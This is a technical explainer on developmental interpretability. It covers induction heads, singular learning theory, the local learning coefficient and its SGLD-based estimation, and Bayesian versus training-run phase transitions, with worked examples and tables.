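# Developmental interpretability: stages and phase transitions in neural network training

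## What developmental interpretability studies

Developmental interpretability studies how a neural network's internal structure forms during training in order to understand the trained network. It is a branch of interpretability, the field in which researchers try to work out what computations a network performs and which parts perform them. Most interpretability research starts with a fully trained network. The central claim of developmental interpretability is that training passes through distinct stages, and that these stages can be seen in measures of the network's complexity even where the loss, the usual measure of progress, shows no visible sign of them.

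Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues introduced the name "developmental interpretability" in July 2023, in a research agenda titled *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They took the name from developmental biology, which explains an organism by the key steps in its development from an embryo. The idea of watching a network form is somewhat older.

### Networks and their training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. In a language model the input is a piece of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For a text of n tokens it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next:

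L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; w)

Here w is the list of all parameters and xᵢ is the i-th token. The loss would be zero if the model always gave the right token a probability of 1, and about 10.8 if it spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

The parameters start at random values, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) improves them. At each step the procedure takes a small batch of data, works out the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest (the gradient, ∇L), and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

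wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ)

The step size η is the learning rate. Practitioners mostly use refined versions of this rule, and "SGD" here refers to the whole family. People often picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of the parameters. Training then follows a path that runs mostly downhill.

The loss curve plots the loss against the number of training steps. It typically falls steeply at first, then more and more slowly, and it looks smooth for long stretches. But the loss is an average over every kind of text in the data, so a model could become much better at one thing, such as closing brackets in code, without noticeably changing the curve.

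To study how a network changes internally during training, researchers save copies of its parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. Each checkpoint is a complete working network, so any experiment that works on the finished model can also be run on the model from step 1,000 or step 50,000.

Developmental interpretability mostly studies transformers, the type of network behind current language models. For each token position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. At first the list encodes only the token at that position. Each layer in turn reads from the residual stream and adds its result back to it. After the last layer, the network converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

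Attention heads are the components of a layer that carry information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the key's position. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from these positions to the residual stream at the current one. Since every head adds to the same stream, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer added.

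### The induction circuit

The best-known case of structure that forms suddenly involves this kind of cooperation between layers. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier parts of its input to predict later parts better, without any change to its parameters. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. The more the earlier text helps the model, the lower the loss at the 500th token is relative to the loss at the 50th.

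They traced much of this ability to a circuit of attention heads in two layers. Suppose that a story mentions "Inspector Okafor" and that some pages later the word "Inspector" comes up again (and suppose, for simplicity, that each word is one token). The circuit handles the case as follows:

1. At every position, a head in the earlier layer attends to the token just before and adds a record of it to the residual stream. The position of "Okafor" thus carries the information that "Inspector" came before it.
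2. At the second "Inspector", a head in the later layer computes a query that matches positions whose record reads "Inspector". It therefore attends to "Okafor".
3. The same head copies what it finds there into the prediction, and the probability of "Okafor" as the next token goes up.

The head in the later layer is the induction head. If B followed A earlier in the text, this head predicts B when A appears again. The rule is general, so it works for names that never occurred in the training data.

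Olsson and colleagues tracked transformers of many sizes through training and found that induction heads formed in a fairly narrow window early on, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In-context learning improved sharply in the same window, and the otherwise smooth loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-layer circuit that induction heads rely on, showed neither the bump nor the sharp improvement. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the job of both heads in the circuit, in-context learning improved sharply in one-layer models too.

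The evidence is stronger for small models than for large ones. When Olsson and colleagues switched off individual heads in small attention-only models, most of the in-context learning disappeared, which is causal evidence. For large models, their evidence was mainly that the two changes coincided. Even so, the result gave researchers a clear example of a specific mechanism, a specific ability and a visible change in the loss curve all appearing at the same point in training.

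### Other roots of the idea

Two more studies from 2022 found similar evidence. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nelson Elhage and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained very small networks to compress many input features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. The features settled into regular geometric arrangements. During training they jumped from one arrangement to another, and the loss dropped abruptly at each jump. Thomas McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, as it learned chess by playing against itself. They tested successive checkpoints for concepts that human players use, and charted when and in which layers each concept became readable from the network's internal activity.

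Naomi Saphra, a researcher on the training of language models, made the general case for working this way in an essay called *Interpretability Creationism*. She advised anyone who analyses a trained model to repeat the analysis on several intermediate checkpoints and ask whether their account of the model's strategy still makes sense given what happened early in training. This takes little extra work, she pointed out, because some families of language models come with public checkpoints from throughout training. In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a September 2025 interview in Quanta Magazine, she gave an example of what analysing only the trained model can miss. Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers intervened during training to prevent such neurons from forming, so the neurons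 may be left over from an early phase, even though the trained network appears to need them.

Timing can also help connect a structure with its function, because a structure responsible for an ability should arise at about the same time as the ability. Saphra described a model trained to fill in missing words that developed one type of internal structure and, straight afterwards, improved rapidly on some difficult points of grammar. The timing alone doesn't show that the structure caused the improvement, since some third change could have caused both. Saphra's remedy is to train the same network many times from different random starting points and check whether the structure and the behaviour still appear together. This is hard to do outside academic-scale models, because companies seldom give outsiders access to intermediate checkpoints, and even more rarely to several training runs of a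 large model.

### The 2023 agenda

Hoogland and his co-authors connected this line of work to singular learning theory (SLT), the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) announced tutorials and research talks, from 19 June to 1 July 2023, on how the theory could contribute to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The developmental interpretability agenda, published on 12 July, outlined the ideas that came out of the meeting.

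Mechanistic interpretability, the established approach, describes a finished network in terms of features (the things it represents) and circuits (the mechanisms that act on them). Hoogland and colleagues' main proposal was to study training one phase transition at a time and build an account of the final network from the sequence. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the organisation of a whole system, as when water freezes. Hoogland and colleagues argued that such changes clearly occur in training, with the induction heads and the toy models as their main examples. They expected transitions to be easy to detect, because in physics some large-scale quantities change dramatically at a transition.

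Another argument was universality, the idea that networks with similar data and architecture pass through the same transitions. If they do, findings about one network will carry over to others. Biology depends on a similar regularity, since no two mice are identical but their organs fit together in the same way. In 2023, universality in neural networks was a hope based on an analogy with statistical physics.

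Hoogland and colleagues' working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in transitions to make them a good way to organise interpretability, but they did not claim that all of it does. They listed several ways the programme could fail, including that transitions might be too rare or too common to be useful. They set aside six months for checks on known examples. For each one, they planned to locate the transitions with several measures, save checkpoints around them, examine those checkpoints with mechanistic interpretability tools, and compare the results with the structures in the finished network.

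The agenda's modest aim was to detect when structural changes happen, narrow each one down to a subset of the weights, and relate it to what the network already computes. Evaluators could use that information to decide when and where to look for dangerous capabilities. The ambitious aim rested on the idea that the history of a network's transitions, together with the more particular knowledge it has picked up from its data, might amount to a description of the algorithm it ends up with. This idea borrowed from the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic under which a program can be identified with a step-by-step record of its construction from basic parts.

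Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, later reviewed the post and called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field. But she thought it should centre on generalisation, meaning why networks do well on data they were not trained on, rather than on phase transitions. In her view, SLT might explain generalisation whether or not phase transitions matter much.

### Two meanings of the name

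Since 2023, people have come to use the term in two senses. The broad sense covers any use of interpretability methods across the checkpoints of a training run. It includes the work of Olsson, McGrath and Saphra, as well as more recent studies that run automated circuit-finding tools on successive checkpoints. This kind of research predates the agenda and does not depend on singular learning theory. Some researchers call it "interpretability-over-time" to distinguish it from the agenda.

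In the narrow sense, developmental interpretability is a specific method with three steps:

1. *From SGD to Bayes.* The researcher models the training run as an idealised Bayesian learning process. A Bayesian learner never settles on a single set of parameters. It keeps a probability distribution over all of them, the posterior, which shifts towards the settings that account best for the data as more data come in. Nobody can carry this out exactly for a large network, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it. With SGD the situation is the reverse: it is easy to run and hard to describe in theory.
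2. *Apply SLT.* The theory predicts that the posterior can shift suddenly from one region of parameters to another as the number of samples grows. It also supplies measuring instruments, above all the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number for the complexity of the network near a given parameter setting.
3. *Back to SGD.* The researcher computes these measures on the checkpoints of a real training run, looks for changes that nobody had noticed, and tries to find out what happened inside the network at each of them.

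The claim that some stages leave no trace in the loss belongs to the narrow sense, since finding them requires measuring something other than the loss. The first step is the most open to doubt, because a sudden shift in a probability distribution is a different kind of event from a sudden change in a single training run. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged this difference but conjectured that most of the abrupt changes seen in training are still transitions in the sense of SLT, because the shape of the loss landscape governs both kinds of event.

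Researchers also had a practical reason to study networks over time. The LLC of a finished network is a single number that reveals little, so measuring it at a few hundred checkpoints gives them more to explain, since the resulting curve can have plateaus and turning points. Finer-grained tools have since made studying networks over time less necessary. In its review of 2024, Timaeus, the nonprofit behind much of this research, wrote that the developmental perspective remained central to its work but that SLT-based interpretability can also be done without it.

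### Who does the work

Timaeus started in October 2023 with a team of four and has worked closely with a group at the University of Melbourne and with independent researchers. In June 2026, three of the agenda's four authors, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, helped found Resolution, a larger nonprofit that also draws on the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution has since merged with Timaeus, according to a job notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

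The programme continues there as one of several research areas. Its founders hope that SLT will show when to intervene during training, and they look to other areas for what behaviour to aim at. In October, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 478* that Resolution had used AI agents to produce a computer-checkable proof of the resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry on which SLT rests, and was already using it to extend parts of the theory.

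## Why learning might proceed in jumps: accuracy against complexity

In SLT, a region of parameters receives more of the posterior if its lowest loss is lower and if more settings near its best point do almost as well. The number of such settings matters more when the learner has seen few samples, but the loss matters increasingly as samples accumulate. The posterior can therefore stay almost entirely in one region over a wide range of sample sizes and then shift to another over a narrow range.

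### Degeneracy

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which every change to the parameters changes the model's predictions. For example, changing the slope or intercept of a straight line fitted to data gives a different line. Neural networks are singular models, in which some parameter changes leave the predictions the same. If a hidden unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's output. Degeneracy is the extent to which the parameters can vary near a given setting without changing the loss.

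Every unit of this kind allows the same rescaling, so rescaling alone would not distinguish one solution from another. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet said that SLT is interesting because different regions of parameter space have different degeneracies, which reflect different ways of modelling the data. For example, if a hidden unit stays off for every input in the data, small changes to its weights have no effect. A network that solves a task with five active units therefore has more weights that can change slightly without effect than a network of the same size that uses fifty.

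### Measuring degeneracy by volume

The LLC expresses degeneracy as a number. Its definition starts from a local minimum w* of the loss, a setting with no better setting close by. "Loss" here means the population loss L, the average over the whole distribution that the training samples come from. Now allow the loss to exceed its minimum by a small amount ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby settings that stay within this allowance. The volume shrinks as ε shrinks, and the LLC describes how fast. For small ε,

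V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The whole number m is the multiplicity, which adds a slowly varying correction when it is greater than 1, and c is a constant. All logarithms in this section are natural. Watanabe discovered this law for the whole parameter space, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum.

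Some small cases can be worked out directly. In each of them the minimum is at zero.

- **L = w².** The loss stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The length of this interval is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- **L = w⁴.** The interval now runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.
- **L = w₁² + w₂².** The settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.
- **L = w₁²w₂².** The loss is zero along both axes, so the low-loss settings form a cross whose arms get thinner away from the centre. Within the square from −1 to 1 on each axis, the area of the cross is 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε). For small ε this is close to 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

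The lower the LLC, the more slowly the region of parameters with loss below ε shrinks as ε falls. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the width of this region shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02 for the loss w², but only from about 0.63 to 0.2 for w⁴, which has the lower LLC.

The LLC also measures complexity, meaning how much information it takes to specify a solution. Halving a small ε divides the volume by 2^λ (when m = 1), so Lau and colleagues describe the LLC as the number of additional bits needed to halve an already small error. For example, a solution with an LLC of 5 needs five more bits for each halving.

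The cross-shaped case occurs in real networks. A network that multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂ computes w₁w₂x. If the right answer is always zero, its squared error is proportional to w₁²w₂², so the error is zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. At the centre of the cross, changing either weight alone keeps the error at zero, but changing both raises it. The low-loss set is therefore not a smooth curve at that point, which geometers call a singularity.

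### Why parameter counts and curvature fall short

In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near its minimum looks like a sum of d squares. The low-loss volume is then proportional to ε^(d/2), and the LLC is d/2. Each parameter contributes 1/2, so counting parameters correctly measures the model's complexity.

In a singular model, the count is too high. A parameter that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing, and one that enters as a fourth power contributes 1/4. The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has three parameters but an LLC of 1, where a regular model of the same size would have 3/2. The LLC also depends on the data, which determine the loss, whereas the number of parameters stays the same whatever the network learns.

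Another common idea is to measure how sharply the loss curves upwards at the minimum. Curvature affects the constant c but not the exponent. For L = 100w² the low-loss interval is ten times shorter than for L = w² at every ε, but both have an LLC of 1/2. Rescaling the weights of a hidden unit, as in the example above, also makes the loss more curved in some directions and less in others without changing the network's function. Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates that preserves the loss.

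Where the curvature is zero, it gives no information about how quickly the loss eventually rises. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ with w₁²w₂⁴. Both have zero curvature in every direction at the origin, yet their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. The standard approximation for regular models fails in such cases because it contains the logarithm of the determinant of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, and this determinant is zero if any direction has no curvature.

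The theorem on the resolution of singularities solves this problem in principle. If the loss is a product of powers, such as w₁²w₂⁴, each variable gives a candidate value of 1 divided by its power, here 1/2 and 1/4. The LLC is the smallest candidate, and the multiplicity is the number of variables that share it. The theorem guarantees that suitable changes of coordinates turn any loss that meets the theory's conditions into such products near its minimum. A change of coordinates stretches or squeezes volume, and the calculation must correct for this. For w₁² + w₂², setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv gives u²(1 + v²), where u has power 2. This change multiplies volumes by |u|, which raises u's candidate from 1/2 to (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the value found above. For most networks of practical interest, nobody can find the right coordinates by hand, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling.

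"Complexity" in this sense is relative to the network. Lau and colleagues constructed a model with one parameter between 0 and 1 that blends a very simple function with a random lookup table:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Here f₁ is the simple function and f₂ is the lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 if f₁ is the right answer but only 1/16 if f₂ is, because the factor w⁸ hardly changes near w = 0. The lookup table is therefore less complex for this model, although it takes far more words to describe. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the LLC may follow ordinary notions of simplicity more closely in realistic networks.

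### The free energy formula

Bayes' rule gives each setting w a posterior density proportional to φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)). Here φ is the prior, the learner's distribution before seeing any data, and Lₙ is the average loss on the n samples seen so far. Adding up this quantity over a region W gives the region's weight before normalisation, and the free energy is the negative logarithm of that weight:

Fₙ(W) = −log ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, with the integral taken over W

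A region with lower free energy has a larger share of the posterior.

An informal argument shows how the LLC enters. If a setting's loss exceeds the region's minimum by 1/n, its weight is smaller than that of the best setting by a factor of about 2.7. Settings with a much larger excess contribute almost nothing. The weight of the region is therefore roughly the weight at its best point, exp(−nL), multiplied by the volume of settings within ε = 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law, this volume is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

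F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

Watanabe proved the formula under certain technical conditions. In the exact version, L is the loss of the region's best setting, averaged over the n samples, and the last term is a random quantity that stays bounded as n grows.

The term nL is the penalty for inaccuracy, and it grows in proportion to the number of samples. The term λ log n is the penalty for complexity, and it grows much more slowly. Between a thousand and a million samples, n increases a thousandfold while log n only doubles. The multiplicity term lowers the free energy of regions with m greater than 1, but only slightly, because log log n is only about 2.6 at a million samples. The constant includes the effects of curvature and of the region's prior probability.

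When two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favors the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the log posterior odds as the difference in their LLCs times log n. If one solution's LLC is lower by 1, its region has about n times as much posterior weight as the other's.

In a regular model every minimum has the same LLC, d/2, so the complexity terms cancel when two minima are compared, leaving only the loss and the constants. As data come in, the posterior gradually narrows into a bell curve around the best setting. Only in singular models can a difference in complexity make the posterior favor a less accurate solution until the learner has enough samples.

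The LLC (λ) also helps determine how well a Bayesian learner generalises. Murfet told Filan that when the number of samples n is large, the learner's expected error on new data exceeds its lowest possible value by about λ/n. This result supports Kosoy's view that SLT could explain generalisation with or without phase transitions. However, it too applies to Bayesian learners and not directly to networks trained with SGD.

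### A crossing in numbers

Suppose that a network could solve a task in two ways. Solution A has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5. Solution B is more accurate and more complex, with a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 20. Leaving out the smaller terms, their free energies are

F(A) = 0.10n + 5 log n

F(B) = 0.09n + 20 log n

| Samples (n) | F(A) | F(B) | Solution with more posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
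| 1,000 | 135 | 228 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,084 | A |
| 14,360 | 1,484 | 1,484 | equal |
| 20,000 | 2,050 | 1,998 | B |

B has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 15 log n, which happens at about 14,360 samples.

The change is abrupt because the posterior weights depend exponentially on the free energies. The odds are about 25 to 1 in favour of A at 14,000 samples and about 320 to 1 in favour of B at 15,000. This 7% increase in data moves almost all of the posterior from A to B, although the solutions and their losses stay the same.

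Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived the general condition for such a crossing. Let ΔL be the loss of B minus the loss of A, and Δλ the LLC of B minus the LLC of A. Setting the two free energies equal gives

n / log n = −Δλ / ΔL

For n greater than about 3, the left-hand side is positive and increases with n. If B has the lower loss, ΔL is negative, so the equation can hold only if Δλ is positive. A more accurate solution can therefore overtake a less accurate one only if its LLC is higher. If B had both the lower loss and the lower LLC, its free energy would be lower at every sample size.

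The constants can shift the crossing point. If the prior gave B's region about 20 times less weight than A's, F(B) would increase by 3 and the crossing would move from 14,360 to about 14,700 samples. The shift is proportionally larger with fewer samples. For one transition in their toy model, Chen and colleagues calculated a crossing at about 327 samples without the constants and about 380 with them. If the constants differ enough, they can also create or remove a crossing, mainly at small sample sizes.

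### The singular learning process

A network has many possible solutions, and the posterior can move through a series of them. Suppose there is also a solution C with a loss of 0.085 and an LLC of 50. C overtakes B when n reaches 6,000 log n, at about 66,600 samples, so the posterior concentrates first around A, then around B from about 14,360 samples, and finally around C. The "singular learning process" is a sequence of this kind, in which the posterior moves to solutions with lower loss and higher LLC as the data accumulate.

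Chen and colleagues showed that each step in such a sequence must add more complexity per unit of accuracy gained than the one before. Going from A to B adds 15 units of LLC and reduces the loss by 0.01, a ratio of 1,500. Going from B to C adds 30 units and reduces the loss by 0.005, a ratio of 6,000. If C instead had a loss of 0.08 and an LLC of 22, it would overtake A at about 7,600 samples, well before B could. The posterior would then move from A straight to C, and B would never hold most of it, even though B is more accurate than A and simpler than C.

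In their paper on transformers, Hoogland and colleagues describe the singular learning process as a sequence of transitions between "increasingly degenerate neighborhoods". This wording can confuse readers, because the neighborhoods in such a sequence become less degenerate. Their preceding example is a move to lower loss and higher LLC, and by their own definition a higher LLC means less degeneracy.

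### From the posterior to a training run

The free energy formula applies to Bayesian learners, not training runs, so Chen and colleagues defined jumps separately for each.

A *Bayesian phase transition* from one region to another takes place at a critical sample size, where the new region's posterior weight overtakes the old region's as the sample size grows. This definition applies even if a third region outweighs both. In the most important case, the new region replaces the old one as the region with the most weight overall.

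A critical point of the loss is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient is zero. Since the gradient determines the size of SGD's steps, training slows down near a critical point, and the loss curve often shows a plateau. In a *dynamical transition*, a single training run moves from the influence of one critical point to that of another, with no other critical point in between.

Either kind of transition can occur without the other. The posterior can shift to any region that gains enough weight, no matter how far away it is or how high the loss is in between. SGD has to pass through the settings in between, so a barrier of high loss can prevent it from reaching the new region. The sample size in the theory also differs from the number of training steps, since a run can go over the same data many times.

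Chen and colleagues conjecture that there is still a link in one direction. Under their *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, dynamical transitions in neural network training have underlying Bayesian phase transitions between the same regions, but some Bayesian transitions may never occur in training. This makes the conjecture in the 2023 agenda more precise. The argument again relies on the geometry of the loss, because critical points shape the path of SGD and also anchor the regions between which the posterior moves. In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues found that the same critical points were involved in both kinds of transition.

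The hypothesis can be tested by checking whether the LLC rises during a dynamical transition. Such a transition lowers the loss, so a Bayesian transition between the same regions would normally require the LLC to rise. A run that moved to a region with both lower loss and lower LLC would be evidence against the hypothesis, because the posterior would have favoured the new region all along. The test is less decisive at small sample sizes, where the constants have more influence.

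Even for Bayesian learners, the theory doesn't guarantee that jumps happen in practice. The formula becomes accurate as the number of samples grows without limit, whereas a crossing happens at a finite number. Murfet acknowledged to Filan that unknown smaller terms could in principle prevent the predicted jumps even in toy systems, so researchers had to look for the jumps in experiments. The proof also assumes a limit on how much the difference in loss between two settings can vary from sample to sample, relative to its average. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

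The step from Bayesian learning to SGD has no general proof. Murfet described it as a prediction one might make by assuming the two learning processes are similar, and then check by experiment. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet still called the idea that SGD finds the solutions favoured by the posterior "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", with some theoretical and experimental support. Kosoy, reviewing the agenda by Hoogland and colleagues, listed this link as one of two key pieces missing from SLT and suggested extending the theory to SGD or another procedure that a computer can actually carry out.

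Some observations also depart from the sequence the theory describes. In the transformers that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained, the estimated LLC fell during some stages while the loss continued to fall. A lower LLC reduces the free energy, but the crossing condition doesn't explain why the posterior would have stayed with the more complex solution until then. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues regard a full theoretical account of these stages as an open problem.

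## Estimating complexity during training

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from the average loss of settings near a checkpoint, because nobody can directly measure the volume of low-loss settings in a space with millions of dimensions. If small random changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, the estimate is low.

### The estimator

The formula is

λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

Here w* is the checkpoint and Lₙ is the average loss on n samples. E stands for an average over settings w that come from the following distribution around w*:

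p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term in the exponent gives more probability to settings with low loss, as Bayes' rule does. The inverse temperature β is below 1, which weakens this effect and makes the distribution more spread out than the posterior. The second term pulls w back towards the checkpoint, and γ sets how strongly.

The volume law explains why this average contains the LLC. If we leave out the spring and assume a multiplicity of 1, the volume of settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε is proportional to ε^λ, so the density of settings at an excess of ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Each of those settings has a weight of exp(−nβε). The excess loss therefore has a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ.

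Watanabe proved that with β = 1/log n, the estimate is correct on average as n approaches infinity, provided that w* is a local minimum and the theory's technical conditions hold.

To draw settings from the distribution, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles SGD with added noise. Each step changes the parameters by

Δw = (s/2) [−nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

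where s is the step size, L is the loss on a small batch, and the noise is an independent random number for each parameter, with variance s. The gradient pushes the parameters downhill, the spring pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. The whole estimate takes four steps:

1. Load the checkpoint and measure its loss.
2. Run the sampler from there for hundreds or thousands of steps and record the batch loss at each one.
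3. Discard the early steps, during which the loss is still rising, and average the rest.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply the difference by nβ.

For n = 1,000,000 samples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000. If the sampler raises the average loss by 0.001, the estimated LLC is about 72. An error of 0.0001 in the average loss would change the estimate by about 7.

### Choosing the settings

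Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't spread out far enough in the time available, so the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the calculation fail.

To find a suitable value they borrow a test from an older sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA calculates an acceptance probability for every proposed step and rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. SGLD accepts every step, but researchers can still calculate the probability as a diagnostic. Lau and colleagues recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average means that the steps are too large. (Their written advice has this backwards, recommending larger steps when the average is too low.)

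A chain is one run of the sampler, and a draw is one setting recorded from it. Chains have to be long enough for the loss to level off. Lau and colleagues warn that if the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate can be seriously low. Running several chains from the same checkpoint reduces random error and shows how much the estimates vary.

The spring has to be stiff enough to stop the sampler from drifting away to settings with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. But if it is too stiff, the draws reflect the spring and not the loss. For troublesome cases, Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps with longer chains. Their own experiments used a wide range of settings:

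| Network | γ | Step size | Length of chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network, about 1,000 parameters | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 steps |
| Deep linear network, about 100 million parameters | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 steps |
| ResNet18, an image classifier | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,500–3,000 steps |
| Classifier of handwritten digits, 1.9 million parameters | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 400 steps |
| Two-layer language model, 3.4 million parameters | 100 | 10⁻³ | 200 draws |

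Researchers need to keep the sampler settings the same to compare checkpoints or training runs. Lau and colleagues therefore calibrated the sampler once for each set of ResNet18 experiments and used those settings at every checkpoint. The settings didn't suit every checkpoint, and a few estimates came out negative or diverged. Lau and colleagues removed these by hand and report that they were too rare to change the curves.

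### How the spring changes the estimate

The effect of the spring can be worked out exactly for the loss L = w²/2, with the checkpoint at the minimum, w* = 0. The true LLC is 1/2. The sampling distribution is proportional to exp(−(nβ + γ)w²/2), which is a bell curve with variance 1/(nβ + γ). The average loss is half the variance, so

λ̂ = (1/2) · nβ/(nβ + γ)

The estimate is close to the true value of 1/2 when γ is much smaller than nβ, but it falls to 1/4 when γ equals nβ.

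For a loss with curvature h, L = hw²/2, the estimate becomes (1/2) · nβh/(nβh + γ). The true LLC is still 1/2 whatever the curvature, but the estimate now depends on h. A value of γ that hardly affects the contribution of a steep direction (large h) can remove most of the contribution of a shallow one (small h).

More degenerate directions are even more sensitive to the spring. For L = w⁴, the spring begins to distort the estimate when γ approaches √(nβ). With a million samples, this threshold is about 270, compared with about 72,000 for L = w²/2.

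In the deep linear networks, γ was 1 and nβ was in the thousands or tens of thousands, so the spring had little effect except in very shallow directions. For the language model, Lau and colleagues used β = 1/log(100) and γ = 100. If they also took n to be 100, nβ was about 22, and a direction with a curvature of 1 would have contributed about 0.09 to the estimate instead of 0.5. The estimate would then be well below the true LLC, though it can still be useful for comparing checkpoints.

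Making the spring as weak as possible can also skew the estimate, because the sampler then explores a larger neighbourhood and may reach a more degenerate solution near the one the researcher wants to measure. *Almost Bayesian* (2025), a paper on the dynamics of SGD, points out that enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise the LLC, because the LLC of a region is the lowest value found at any of its best points.

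### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, but midway through training the loss is usually still falling, so most checkpoints lie on a slope. The simplest example is a linear loss, L = gw, with the checkpoint at w* = 0.

The sampler drifts downhill until the pull of the spring balances the slope, at w = −nβg/γ on average. The average loss there is −nβg²/γ, while the loss at the checkpoint is zero. The estimate is therefore

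λ̂ = −(nβg)²/γ

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a volume exponent and can't be negative, so this negative estimate is not an LLC. Its magnitude also depends on the localization strength γ, halving when γ doubles.

Real checkpoints combine slopes and curves. Suppose that a network has ten directions with loss w²/2 and one direction with loss 0.1w, and that nβ is 100. The contributions of separate directions add up:

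| γ | Ten curved directions | One sloping direction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.55 | −10.00 | −5.45 |
| 100 | 2.50 | −1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.35 |

The curved directions alone have a true LLC of 5, and none of the estimates is close to that. Stiffening the spring first raises the estimate by suppressing the effect of the slope, then lowers it by suppressing the curved directions too.

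A saddle point is a critical point where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. In a direction with loss −hw²/2, the spring's stiffness must exceed nβh, or the sampler will keep moving downhill, away from the saddle point. Even then, the direction contributes negatively to the complexity estimate. These problems matter for developmental interpretability because training may slow down near saddle points as well as near minima.

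If the settings stay the same, a change in the estimate beyond sampling error still shows that the landscape around the checkpoint has changed. But a rise doesn't always mean the network has become more complex. In the example with γ = 100, halving the slope from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the estimate from 1.50 to 2.25, as much as three additional curved directions would.

Repeating the measurements with several values of γ can help separate these explanations. A linear slope's contribution is inversely proportional to γ, whereas a curved direction's contribution hardly changes as long as the spring is weak compared with the curvature. A rise is therefore less likely to come from a slope if it appears at the same point in training and has a similar size for several weak springs. The timing of plateaus and turning points can be more reliable than the height of the curve, but it also needs checking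 with different settings.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues discuss the problem in an appendix to their paper on transformers. They obtained stable estimates throughout training when the spring was stiff enough, and Chen and colleagues had also found that estimates away from minima behaved sensibly. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues leave the explanation as an open problem, but suggest that the procedure may measure the LLC of another function that does have a critical point at the checkpoint.

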